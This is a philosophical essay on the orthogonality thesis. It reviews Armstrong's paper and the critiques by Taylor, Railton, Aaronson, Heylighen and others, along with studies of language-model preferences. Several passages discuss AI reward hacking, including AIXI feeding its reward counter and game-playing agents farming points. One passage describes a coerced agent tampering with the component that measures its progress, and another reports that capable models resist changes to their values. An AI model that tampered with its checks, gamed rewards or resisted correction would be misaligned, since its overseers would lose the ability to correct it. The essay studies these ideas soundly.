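In the draft, Armstrong said one could plug any utility function into AIXI. A commenter replied that this was false because AIXI can maximize only what comes in through its senses, so if it found a way to feed its paperclip counter a huge number, it would do that instead of making paperclips. Armstrong said he would see what he could rescue. The published paper makes the claim only for "measurable" goals, each paired with a reward signal. A footnote says that measuring a goal raises subtle problems, which the paper does not address.

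This restriction rules out many goals, because no device can measure whether people are kind when nobody is observing them, or whether a forest will still be standing a thousand years after the machine stops working. Even when a device can measure something, AIXI pursues it only as a means to reward. An AIXI that makes paperclips and an AIXI that makes staples therefore have the same final goal. So AIXI illustrates just one final goal, whereas Bostrom's thesis requires that agents could have nearly any.

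One column is still enough to answer someone who thinks intelligence must bring morality, because a machine whose only goal is a number is no more moral than one whose only goal is paperclips.

Another commenter doubted that AIXItl would be intelligent at all, even with unlimited resources. In the draft, Armstrong had called the thesis "trivially true" in the extreme theoretical case, but he changed this to "seems true" in the published paper.

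### The ideal designer

Armstrong next argues that such an agent could exist in our universe. He imagines giving AIXI, or something like it, the job of designing one. This ideal designer wants some goal G achieved, so it designs the best physically possible agent for achieving G. Armstrong says it doesn't matter that the designer itself is impossible, because if it could succeed in the thought experiment, the agent it designs can exist.

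An ideal designer could design any agent that is possible, but no others. It could not design a kettle that boils water without using energy, and it could not design a brilliant agent with goal G if the way minds work rules one out. The thought experiment sets aside the limits of human cleverness, but it does not show that such an agent is possible.

Armstrong replies by listing what anyone who denies the thesis has to accept. For some goal G:

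- No efficient real-world algorithm can have goal G.
- A designer with goal G and unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail to make one.
- A highly motivated human society would also fail, even with a million years and huge resources.
- A rich human society that was highly motivated to achieve G could not achieve it, and neither could any alien society.
- No training by rewards and no evolutionary pressure could produce an efficient agent with goal G.

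He calls these "extraordinarily strong claims", especially the one about human societies achieving G, which he thinks contradicts everything we know about human nature. His objection deserves some weight, since people can organize themselves to do almost anything if they are paid enough. But like Arbital's story about aliens who buy paperclips, it shows only that people could pursue G as a means to something else.

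### Is the list fair?

The list makes denying the thesis seem to require accepting more than it does. Armstrong admits that the later claims follow from the first, so anyone who accepts the first has nothing more to defend. The same sort of list would also make any impossibility sound incredible. Anyone who denies that a kettle could work without energy must accept that an ideal engineer would fail to design one, and that a rich society with a million years to work on it would fail too. These claims also sound extraordinary, but they are true. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* makes a similar point about a second list near the end of Armstrong's paper, arguing that any law of physics would have looked wildly improbable if someone had speculated about it long before its discovery.

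A commenter on the *General purpose intelligence* draft raised a different problem. The claims are strong if they concern one goal picked in advance, but the denier says only that there is *some* such goal. Suppose there are 1,000 goals, each with an independent 0.1% chance of being impossible for an efficient agent. The chance that at least one is impossible is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The objection is correct, but one exception wouldn't refute Armstrong, because he defends "more or less any" goal. An opponent has to rule out a large range of goals, and Armstrong should have said so in his list.

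The burden of proof depends on what each side claims. Another commenter thought that defending an "orthogonality thesis" was a tactical mistake because it gives the defenders something to prove, when anyone who says that superintelligence implies something about an agent's goals should have to argue for it. That seems a fair reply to someone who simply assumes that a clever machine will be good, the opponent Armstrong had in mind. But it doesn't show that a clever machine with bad goals is possible, as the restricted thesis claims.

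### Human-level machines

Armstrong next considers AIs that can do any task at least as well as an average human. He assumes that people can build them and asks what goals they could have. If an AI has a separate utility function, its designers can replace that function with another, so the thesis is trivially true of that design. He then sets this case aside, because humans and neural networks don't have a separate utility function.

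Armstrong's main argument for other designs is that humans already want very different things. His examples include saints, serial killers, firefighters, conceptual artists and "instinctive accountants". He thinks that if people can build human-level AI at all, they could build one with any goal a human has ever had, for instance by digitally copying that person's brain.

One commenter accepted the basic point but objected that some of these are not really final goals, since some serial killers, for example, dislike their compulsion to kill. Armstrong answered that he needs only some people who do have the goal for its own sake. Another commenter asked whether human motives are so diverse, since everyone may be after pleasure, in which case the saint and the firefighter would share one final goal.

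Armstrong can reply that designers could go beyond the human range. They might reward a copy of a saint for being ever more saintly. Or they might take a charity worker devoted to saving distant lives and replace "saving lives" with "maximising the number of paperclips in the universe". He grants that this last idea is speculative.

Armstrong also suggests turning instrumental goals into final ones. People do a much wider range of things as means than they want for their own sake. Someone held at gunpoint might spend all day putting sharks into tanks, and would be as intelligent as before. Armstrong proposes building a similar threat into a machine with two parts. One part does the thinking, and the other measures progress toward G and punishes the first if there isn't enough.

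G is then probably not the machine's final goal. A person with a gun to their head does what the gunman says, but also watches for a chance to grab the gun. Similarly, the thinking part wants to avoid punishment, so it has a strong reason to tamper with the part that measures progress. Armstrong suggests that if it is anything like a human, it will soon adopt the goal as its own, as some hostages come to side with their captors. But most people who do routine work for money don't come to value it for its own sake. The combined machine may still pass Armstrong's test for having a goal, as long as it can't escape.

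Finally, designers could combine two agents into one algorithm and give them some way to negotiate a joint objective. Armstrong expects little loss of intelligence, because committees of two can work very well. He concludes that people could almost certainly give a human-level AI any goal that humans can understand.

A Kantian can accept most of this, because Kant knew that clever people can be scoundrels, and human-level machines with bad goals would be similar cases.

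### Incompleteness and convergence

Armstrong thinks the thesis is most vulnerable when it comes to superintelligence. People would have to create a superintelligence by some process, such as letting an AI improve itself, and that process might not be able to produce every goal. He distinguishes two ways for the thesis to fail:

- **Incompleteness:** there are large categories of goals that no superintelligence designed by us could have.
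- **Convergence:** all human-designed superintelligences would have one of a small set of goals.

In the draft, incompleteness required only "some goals" to be out of reach. A commenter complained that convergence was trivially true, because superintelligences designed by humans are a tiny fraction of all possible ones, and asked what "small" was relative to. The published paper keeps the same definition of convergence but adds that "small" means smaller than the range of current human motivations.

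Incompleteness would be enough to refute the thesis, but Armstrong argues mainly against convergence, because that is what people usually have in mind. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that he is arguing against a needlessly strong version of the opposing view. The objection is mostly right, though Armstrong says his argument also works, less well, against incompleteness.

Armstrong starts with the choice of words. It sounds plausible that all rational beings designed by humans would follow the same morality, but ridiculous that all "superefficient algorithms" designed by humans would accomplish the same task. He borrows a question from Paul Crowley, who commented on the draft, about how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry. The question works well for chess computers, but Müller and Cannon would say that it concerns the wrong kind of intelligence,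 because a chess computer never thinks about the hungry and a superintelligence would.

### The designer who tries to avoid convergence

Armstrong's more serious argument is about designers who expect convergence and try to prevent it. Someone with a particular goal would want their superintelligence to share it, and an AI improving itself would have the same reason to keep its goal. Designers with immoral goals would do everything they could to make the AI indifferent to morality. If convergence is true, all these attempts must fail for the vast majority of goals.

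This makes convergence harder to believe, because a tendency that most designs share is much more plausible than one that no design can escape. But effort can't produce an agent that is impossible. Suppose a couple educate their daughter so that she can run the family's betting shops, and ask her teachers not to change her ambitions. If the education that makes her capable also changes what she wants, the teachers can't do what the parents ask. Armstrong relies on his first stage to establish that a superintelligence with goal G can exist, but that stage didn't show it.

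One commenter suggested that a mind might need the ability to solve confusing philosophical problems to improve itself beyond a certain point, and that this ability might lead every mind that has it to converge on one particular goal as the right one. Armstrong answered that we don't know enough to deny this or to call it likely. He asked why the suggestion would seem more plausible for philosophical ability than for mathematical ability.

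The commenter replied that creatures able to use philosophy to improve how they make decisions also tend to use it to choose their goals, and that philosophers dislike anything arbitrary. A third person answered that avoiding arbitrary beliefs helps an agent achieve its goals, whatever they are, but avoiding arbitrary goals does not. This is a good answer if an agent changes its goals only when that serves the goals it already has, but people who think some beliefs motivate by themselves reject that premise. The original commenter still thought convergence was more probable than "very unlikely".

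Armstrong also asks why a designer who fails to give an agent the intended goal should be expected to give it a moral one by accident. Accidents and bugs should produce a *wider* range of goals, unless something pulls those goals together, as the bowl does with the marble. Another commenter suggested that a superintelligence could perhaps have nearly any goal for a while, but that the smallest drift would carry it to the right one. If so, the restricted thesis would survive, since it is about which agents can exist and not how long they last, but people would have much less to fear from bugs.

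The same commenter suggested that defenders of orthogonality need an "Upscalability thesis", the claim that if an agent with some goal is possible, a much more intelligent agent with that goal is possible too. The last stage has to establish this claim, and the accountant's wife denies it. Her husband shows that a fairly clever man can want his neighbour ruined, but she doubts that a much cleverer man could.

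### The oracle

Armstrong's best argument uses an oracle, meaning a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. People could connect an oracle to a human-level AI that wants paperclips. The human-level AI would ask the oracle what each of several actions would lead to, then take the one that would produce the most paperclips. Together they would form a superintelligent system whose goal is to make paperclips. The same method works for any goal a human-level AI can have. So if superintelligences can't have such goals, nobody can build an oracle.

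One difficulty is that a human-level AI can ask the oracle only about plans it has thought of. A mediocre chess player who could find out the result of every legal move would play perfectly, because there are seldom more than a few dozen, but nobody has a list of all the things one could do in the world. The AI could get around this by asking whether, of all the plans that fit into a million bits, the one that would lead to the most paperclips begins with a 1. Then it could ask about the next bit, and after a million questions it would have the whole plan, provided the oracle can answer them.

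Armstrong adds that every superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its actions to choose between them. Convergence would mean that only AIs with certain goals could have this general skill, and that they would lose it if their goals changed.

A Kantian can deny that an oracle is possible without claiming that a superintelligence would lose its ability to predict whenever someone wanted to misuse the prediction. A pharmacist who refuses to tell a poisoner the fatal dose still knows what it is. Likewise, a superintelligence might always be able to predict what would happen, but withhold some predictions because it cared how people used them. An oracle has to answer anyway, so it must be a superintelligence without moral motives, or with moral motives too weak to stop it. People who think that every superintelligence would be moral already deny that there could be one, so the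 argument can't force them to change their minds.

The example of an oracle makes the position of the draft's readers less attractive. An oracle has no bizarre obsession, so denying that one could exist sounds less reasonable than denying that a superintelligence could be obsessed with paperclips. To say that nobody could ever build a machine that is extremely good at answering questions, and answers whatever it is asked, one needs a theory of why skill at prediction can't exist without concern for others, which the draft's readers did not provide.

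Armstrong proposes several other ways to get a superintelligence to serve an arbitrary goal, such as having a committee of lesser AIs check everything it does, but he concedes that some of these methods may not work.

### What a Kantian can concede

A Kantian can accept the oracle argument and still think that every fully rational being is moral. The combined system is efficient in Armstrong's sense, but it might be better to describe it as an unintelligent agent consulting an excellent oracle than as a single, highly intelligent agent. Armstrong would be unlikely to object to this. When a commenter asked what he hoped a moral realist would think after reading the paper, he imagined one who still believed that all rational beings will be moral but had begun to worry that "AI, while efficient, may not end up being rational".

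Followers of Alan Gewirth can make the same concession. The published paper mentions Gewirth, along with *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality*, to explain why the thesis needs defending. Gewirth argued that every agent must respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being or contradict itself. Armstrong doesn't say what is wrong with this argument, and he doesn't need to, because even if it is sound, a machine could contradict itself in this way and still make paperclips very efficiently, just as people demand rights for themselves that they deny to others.

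A Kantian can't concede that a *single* mind could reason superbly about everything else and be unmoved by reasons about what to aim at. The oracle argument doesn't show that such a mind is possible, because it relies on joining two systems. That limitation doesn't matter to someone worried about what the combined system would do.

Armstrong may not have been the best person to anticipate such replies. A commenter urged him to write the most damaging attack he could on his own paper, as if he were one of the people he wanted to convince. He answered that he had tried and failed, though he could have done it for theism.

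### A section Armstrong cut

The draft also contained a "Bayesian Orthogonality thesis", which the published paper leaves out. This was the claim that, *as far as we know now*, people could build a superintelligence with more or less any goal. Armstrong expected the claim to narrow as researchers learned how AIs would work and what their designers would want from them. He wrote that it would probably have "pretty much collapsed" by the eve of the first AIs, because some goals would by then be far more likely than the rest. A commenter pointed out that a Bayesian deals in probabilities, not possibilities, and that the thesis was clearly wrong if it meant that every goal was equally likely.

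The same commenter predicted that a typical AI researcher would read the paper, agree that people could build machines with terrible goals if they tried, and add that their own approach would probably lead to a benevolent one. Armstrong promised a disclaimer, and in the published version he writes that the paper's relevance for designers is mainly as a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals, so they will have to carefully build them in. The typical researcher could agree with that too. Such a researcher may be far too confident, but showing this would take evidence about how people build these machines.

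## From possible agents to likely ones

Bostrom and Armstrong addressed what values superintelligent machines *could* have, whereas Chalmers had asked what values they *would* have. A researcher who trusts the usual methods can therefore accept Bostrom and Armstrong's arguments and still not be worried.

Suppose there are 100 kinds of final goal, and a superintelligence could have any of them. Suppose also that 95% of realistic training runs end in one of three goals, and the other 97 share the remaining 5% equally, so that each turns up about once in 1,900 runs. The orthogonality thesis is true in this world, but anyone predicting the next machine's goal should think mainly about the three common ones.

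Whether people are safe depends on which three goals are the likely ones. The next machine has at least a 95% chance of caring about us if all three include human welfare, and at most a 5% chance if none does. The thesis is true in both cases. We also can't find the probability by counting goals, because training doesn't make them all equally likely. If only three of the 100 goals include human welfare, the chance that a machine will care about us need not be 3%.

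The figure of 95% also depends on who builds the machines and how. Someone who wants a machine with the 57th goal will train it differently. Rare results also matter more when there are many training runs. If companies do 20 independent runs, the chance that at least one produces a machine with a goal other than the three common ones is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The accountant's wife could retreat to a claim about likelihood. If she met a genius with a grudge, she could say that hardly any geniuses have one. Neither the orthogonality thesis nor Armstrong's "extremely little constraint" would give her a reason to change her mind.

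*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* warns that the statistical reading of "orthogonal" would imply that people are extremely unlikely to succeed in giving AI suitable goals. But even the statistical reading doesn't imply this, because intelligence and goals would also be uncorrelated if every machine cared about people.

### Do some goals fit intelligence better than others?

Taylor (2024), in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, points out that Bostrom's "could in principle" allows some combinations of intelligence and goals to be much more natural than others. She therefore concentrates on Arbital's strong form of the thesis, which says that giving an intelligent agent a goal involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. In terms of the length of the agent's program, she takes this to mean roughly

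length(agent) ≈ length(intelligence) + length(goal) + a constant.

Length affects likelihood if, as in Solomonoff induction, each extra bit halves a program's weight. Adding lengths then multiplies weights, so one goal would be more common than another by the same factor at every level of intelligence. But suppose that wanting paperclips takes 10 extra bits to fit into a superintelligent mind and none to fit into a simple one. Paperclip maximizers would then be about 1,000 times (2¹⁰) rarer among superintelligences than the formula predicts. They would still be possible. (Nobody knows how closely real training resembles a draw weighted in this way.)

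Taylor expects misfits of this sort. Her "obliqueness thesis" is that values tend to change as intelligence increases, but don't all converge on the same point. She argues for this partly from consistency. A man who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will pay a penny for each swap and end up with the drink he started with. Very intelligent agents will tend to avoid losing money like this, while less intelligent ones can't do enough calculation to keep their preferences consistent. So some patterns of preference go with high intelligence and others with low. This seems right, but it restricts only the pattern, and an agent that always prefers more paperclips to fewer is consistent.

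Taylor also argues that goals depend on how an agent divides up the world, as Totschnig did with his example of phlogiston. She suggests that paperclips seem most relevant to minds about as intelligent as ours, and that a mind with a better theory of what exists would find them a less natural category. That may be so, but physicists still want chairs even though they know that chairs don't appear in their equations, so a better theory doesn't necessarily change what an agent wants.

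Her most technical argument is that behavior can't show where an agent's beliefs stop and its values begin. Suppose an agent chooses the action *a* with the highest score

Σ P(*w*) U(*a*, *w*),

where P(*w*) is how probable it thinks the state of the world *w* is, and U(*a*, *w*) is how much it values the result of doing *a* in that state. Now multiply each P(*w*) by some positive number *k*(*w*), rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and divide each U(*a*, *w*) by the same *k*(*w*). Every action's score changes by the same factor, so the agent makes the same choice. A woman who takes an umbrella may think rain unlikely but hate getting wet, or think it likely and mind only a little. Since beliefs obviously change with intelligence, Taylor doubts that there is a separate set of values that doesn't. She considers this argument weaker than the one about consistency, and engineers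 who can look inside a machine are not limited to watching what it does.

None of this implies that the changes will be for the better, and Taylor doesn't claim that they will. Wei Dai commented on her essay that getting AI's goals right matters as much as ever, as long as mature superintelligences could have different values and only some of those values suit us. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an online essay that builds on Taylor's, accepts the paperclip maximizer as showing that intelligence doesn't guarantee human values, but denies that such a "dumb target" would survive open-ended reflection. If that is right, paperclip maximizers could be rare even if training often produced them, because they would soon abandon that goal.

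### Growing up clever and good

Taylor's arguments would apply to almost any change in values. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, gives a reason to expect a change for the better. He suspects a "root connection" between moral learning and other kinds of learning.

Railton's main evidence is how children learn. A baby has to trust her eyes, and the people around her, before she has evidence that they are reliable, because she could never get that evidence otherwise. In their second year, children try to help strangers who are struggling with a task, without the promise of a reward. By three or four, they question an adult's rule if they think it harmful or unfair. A child has to see things from other people's point of view to predict what they will do, and she needs the same skill to treat them well. He adds that two-year-olds are said to be about as good as chimpanzees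 of the same age at solving problems alone. Humans pull ahead because they work together and share what they learn.

He also points to research on psychopaths, who tend to have trouble paying attention, controlling impulses and foreseeing bad outcomes, even for themselves. He grants that manipulative people can be clever and do well for a long time. But they do so by exploiting a community that other people keep going, and no known community consists mainly of people like them.

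This makes the link plausible for creatures that grow up as we do. However, the child's trust and helpfulness come early and help to make her intelligent, rather than resulting from her intelligence. A machine that became intelligent in some other way, such as by training on most of the internet, might never need them. It might also cooperate only with other machines. Railton's example is a community of self-driving cars that learn faster by sharing their data, but such cars could share all of it with one another without caring about cyclists. He thinks superintelligent machines should see that we are more valuable as partners than as "peons or fodder", especially if we let them grow up as our partners in learning. That depends on our still having something to offer them, which Chalmers doubted.

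Dung accepts that Railton's view is compatible with the orthogonality thesis as stated, but thinks it conflicts with the spirit of the thesis, because it would make a superintelligence with bad goals very unlikely. Dung replies that moral reasoning need not produce moral motives. This reply works better against Müller and Cannon than against Railton, since a toddler who helps a stranger is doing more than reasoning.

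In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson bases his argument on the education of adults. He accepts that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as some brilliant people now care mostly about heroin. But he calls this a "nontrivial achievement", because when intelligence and goals are that far apart, someone has normally worked to separate them. He therefore rejects the "practically-relevant version" of the orthogonality thesis and accepts at most a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis". The heroin example doesn't help him much, since brilliant people become addicts without anyone working to change their goals.

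He argues that education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them. It has widened their sympathies and helped to end slavery. If the practical version were true, he says, we couldn't regard knowledge as a means of moral improvement. But even if education improves people's goals, a machine might not respond to learning as a pupil does. Hume would say that education extends a sympathy people already have, which a machine might lack.

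Aaronson also treats the Second World War as a test of the thesis, arguing that the more moral side won partly because it attracted cleverer people. Like his remark about scientists and the Nazis, this is weak evidence because many of those people had fled for their lives. He still gave the race to build generative AI about a 2% chance of playing a central part in human extinction, and a similar or higher chance of playing a central part in saving humanity.

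Aaronson doesn't say how large his angle is. Taylor very roughly guesses that intelligence and values are "3 degrees off", meaning that they almost line up, though she admits it is unclear what question she is answering. A correlation can be represented as the cosine of an angle, so 90 degrees means no correlation, 80 degrees means 0.17, and 3 degrees means 0.999. Aaronson may therefore disagree more with Taylor, his fellow critic of orthogonality, than with Bostrom. But nobody can measure the angle without first putting goals in some order.

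### Knowing what is relevant

Chalmers wondered in his footnote on architectures whether keeping values separate from reasoning would be an effective way to build AI. Francis Heylighen argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that it would not work at all in the real world, because values determine what a mind pays attention to. A chess player has about 30 moves to choose from on each of about 60 turns, which makes 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences. Nobody could examine them all, and there are many more choices in life than in chess. A machine that wanted only paperclips would have to consider everything that might get in its way, including termites, sunspots and nesting birds, and would never finish.

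Evolution solved this problem by giving living things many values, each of which makes certain features of a situation stand out. Language models solve it by learning from human writing what is likely to come next, and Heylighen thinks they also pick up human values from that writing. A model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is…" will almost never write that it is OK. If someone asks it to design the best possible paperclip factory, it won't suggest using people as raw material. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models.

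The existence claim would be in doubt if no agent with a single goal could cope with the real world. But chess programs have at most one goal, which is to win, and they beat every human without examining 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences. They have learned which positions tend to lead to a win, so an agent can learn what is relevant from a single goal. A good sense of relevance doesn't have to be a moral one either. A burglar and a surveyor who walk round the same house will notice different things, and the burglar may well notice more.

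Heylighen is more convincing about what is likely. A model that has learned from human writing will surely be more inclined to condemn murder than a program picked at random. But people also write propaganda and crime novels, and models learn from those too. Heylighen himself thinks models need guardrails against helping people make bombs, and he imagines a model that looks for damaging information about its user's boss to save the user's job. If human writing made unethical answers as improbable as he suggests, models would have little need for guardrails.

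### What reinforcement learning suggests

Dung thinks current methods of training machines give some support to the orthogonality thesis. Dung says that to undermine the thesis, a critic has to show that an agent needs particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities. Railton and Heylighen come close to arguing this, but reinforcement learning seems to count against it. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things out and adjusts itself to get more of a reward. Its designers can choose almost any reward, and the system can become excellent at getting it. If we treat the reward as the system's final goal and its skill at getting the reward as its intelligence, the two are independent.

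Even a badly chosen reward can produce great skill. Programs that play video games often find a way to collect points without playing properly, for instance by going round in circles endlessly. No sensible person would want to do this for its own sake, but the program may be better than any human at getting points.

Dung acknowledges that the reward can't be too rare, or the system will have nothing to learn from. The argument also assumes that having a goal is little more than showing a certain pattern of behavior, and it may not apply to machines that learn in other ways, such as by imitating examples. Above all, many different rewards can produce skill at a game, but it is an open question whether equally varied rewards could produce skill at almost everything. If only a few rewards can, then general intelligence does limit an agent's goals. Dung calls these reasons tentative and says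 that most of the paper is a defence against objections.

Another problem is that the system may end up wanting something other than the reward. A dog that gets a biscuit for bringing in the newspaper may come to want biscuits, its owner's approval, or just to carry newspapers. If goals do follow rewards fairly closely, the most likely goals are the ones that companies reward, along with whatever those rewards measure by mistake. The three common goals in the invented example would then reflect an industry's habits, and a change in those habits could replace them with three others.

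### Do capable models want the same things?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models to see what they prefer. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked each model to choose between two of them. They swapped the order of the options, in case a model tended to pick whichever came first. They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, looking for the values that best fitted the model's choices according to the formula

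P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)).

Here Φ is the standard function that turns a point on a bell curve into a probability. For example, if the parrot has an average utility of 1.0, a free umbrella has 0.4, and both have a spread of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot about 80% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more consistent preferences, as one would expect from Taylor's argument about consistency. In the largest models, preferences among three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle, like the one with tea, coffee and juice, less than 1% of the time. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models also picked the option they ranked highest more than 60% of the time.

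Mazeika and colleagues also compared the utilities of every pair of models and found that models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, had more similar preferences. They suspect this is because developers train large models on much of the same text.

Part of the increase may come from less noise in the models' answers. If weak models answer partly at random, their measured preferences will differ even if their underlying preferences are similar. Suppose two models' real preferences have a correlation of 0.8. If only 40% of the variation in each model's measured utilities is real and the rest is noise, the measured correlation will be about 0.32 (0.8 × 0.4). If 90% is real, it will be 0.72, and the models will seem to have converged even though their real preferences haven't changed.

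The shared preferences were not always good. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about 10 American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. More capable models were generally more opposed to gaining power by force, but they were also less willing to have their values changed. When Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to match the preferences of a citizen assembly, its political bias fell, and the change carried over to new scenarios. So training can change the preferences a model picks up by default.

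The study is evidence about the likely preferences of language models trained in similar ways on similar text. It is weaker evidence about intelligence as such, since the 23 models have so much of their training in common. It also can't refute the existence claim, because a trend among 23 models doesn't show that a model with quite different preferences is impossible.

Myers and Everett report in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* that there is growing evidence that more capable models also agree more with human moral intuitions. They attribute this largely to expensive safety training, and say that a capable model without it doesn't show the same agreement. Heylighen would attribute more of the agreement to the human writing that models learn from. Researchers could test these explanations by comparing equally capable models that had learned from different texts and had different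 amounts of safety training. If Myers and Everett are right, the link between capability and moral agreement could disappear once companies stop paying for that training.

### What people expect

Myers and Everett mainly tested whether ordinary people expect more intelligent machines to be more moral. They ran nine experiments with nearly 4,000 participants, mostly British, and registered their plans in advance. In one experiment, 695 people read about either an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom. Some read that experts had found the agent extremely intelligent, and others read that its intelligence was very low. People rated the intelligent agents as more moral, whether human or artificial.

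In another experiment, with 739 people, some read that the agent had very low intelligence and then that a scientific breakthrough had made it superhuman. Reading about the breakthrough raised their ratings of Tom's morality by about 0.2 points on a scale from 1 to 7, and of OmegaAI's by about 1.1.

Myers and Everett asked separately about moral competence, such as understanding norms and predicting harm, and moral motivation, such as wanting to help and to be fair, because people might have meant only that a clever machine would know the moral rules. They also told participants that "intelligence" meant only skill at achieving one's goals, whatever they are, which is close to Bostrom's definition. Among 362 people, the breakthrough raised ratings of moral competence by about 2.4 points for Tom and slightly more for OmegaAI. It also raised ratings of moral motivation, by about 0.8 points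 for Tom and 1.8 for OmegaAI. Myers and Everett find the larger rise in moral motivation for OmegaAI remarkable, since they think there is less reason to expect intelligence and moral motivation to be linked in machines than in people.

They call this a "moral illusion", which may be too harsh. The participants knew almost nothing about OmegaAI except how intelligent it was, so they had to guess the rest. If more capable models do tend to behave better at present, the guess was sensible, even if the participants made it for the wrong reason. Also, in the experiments with a breakthrough, the agent started with very low intelligence. People may think a very stupid machine has no motives, in which case the results don't show that they expect a brilliant machine to be kinder than a clever one.

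People also didn't assume that an intelligent machine would be safe. In the last experiment, 365 people used a slider to rate how the breakthrough would change the agent. On average, they expected both Tom and OmegaAI to become more trustworthy and more dangerous. In other experiments, more intelligence made OmegaAI seem slightly less dangerous or made no difference. These opinions are not evidence about what machines will be like.

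### What the existence claim is still good for

Someone who argues that a machine must be safe because it is extremely intelligent assumes that *every* extremely intelligent machine is safe. A single possible exception defeats that assumption, and if the orthogonality thesis is true, almost every bad goal provides one. To find out whether a particular machine is safe, we would have to examine its training and behavior.

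The existence claim doesn't refute the more modest argument that an intelligent machine is *probably* safe. Similarly, a passenger can be right to expect a safe landing even though a crash is possible. But airlines inspect their engines because crashes are possible, and the passenger would have much less reason to feel confident if airlines had stopped inspecting them because modern engines are so powerful.

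The claim matters most when someone wants a dangerous machine. A figure like 95% describes what happens when people use the usual methods for the usual purposes, and someone who wants a machine that doesn't care whether people die won't limit themselves to them. If such a machine is possible and they can afford to build it, its rarity among other people's training runs won't protect us. Only an unbreakable link between intelligence and goodness would, and Railton, Aaronson and Taylor don't claim that there is one.
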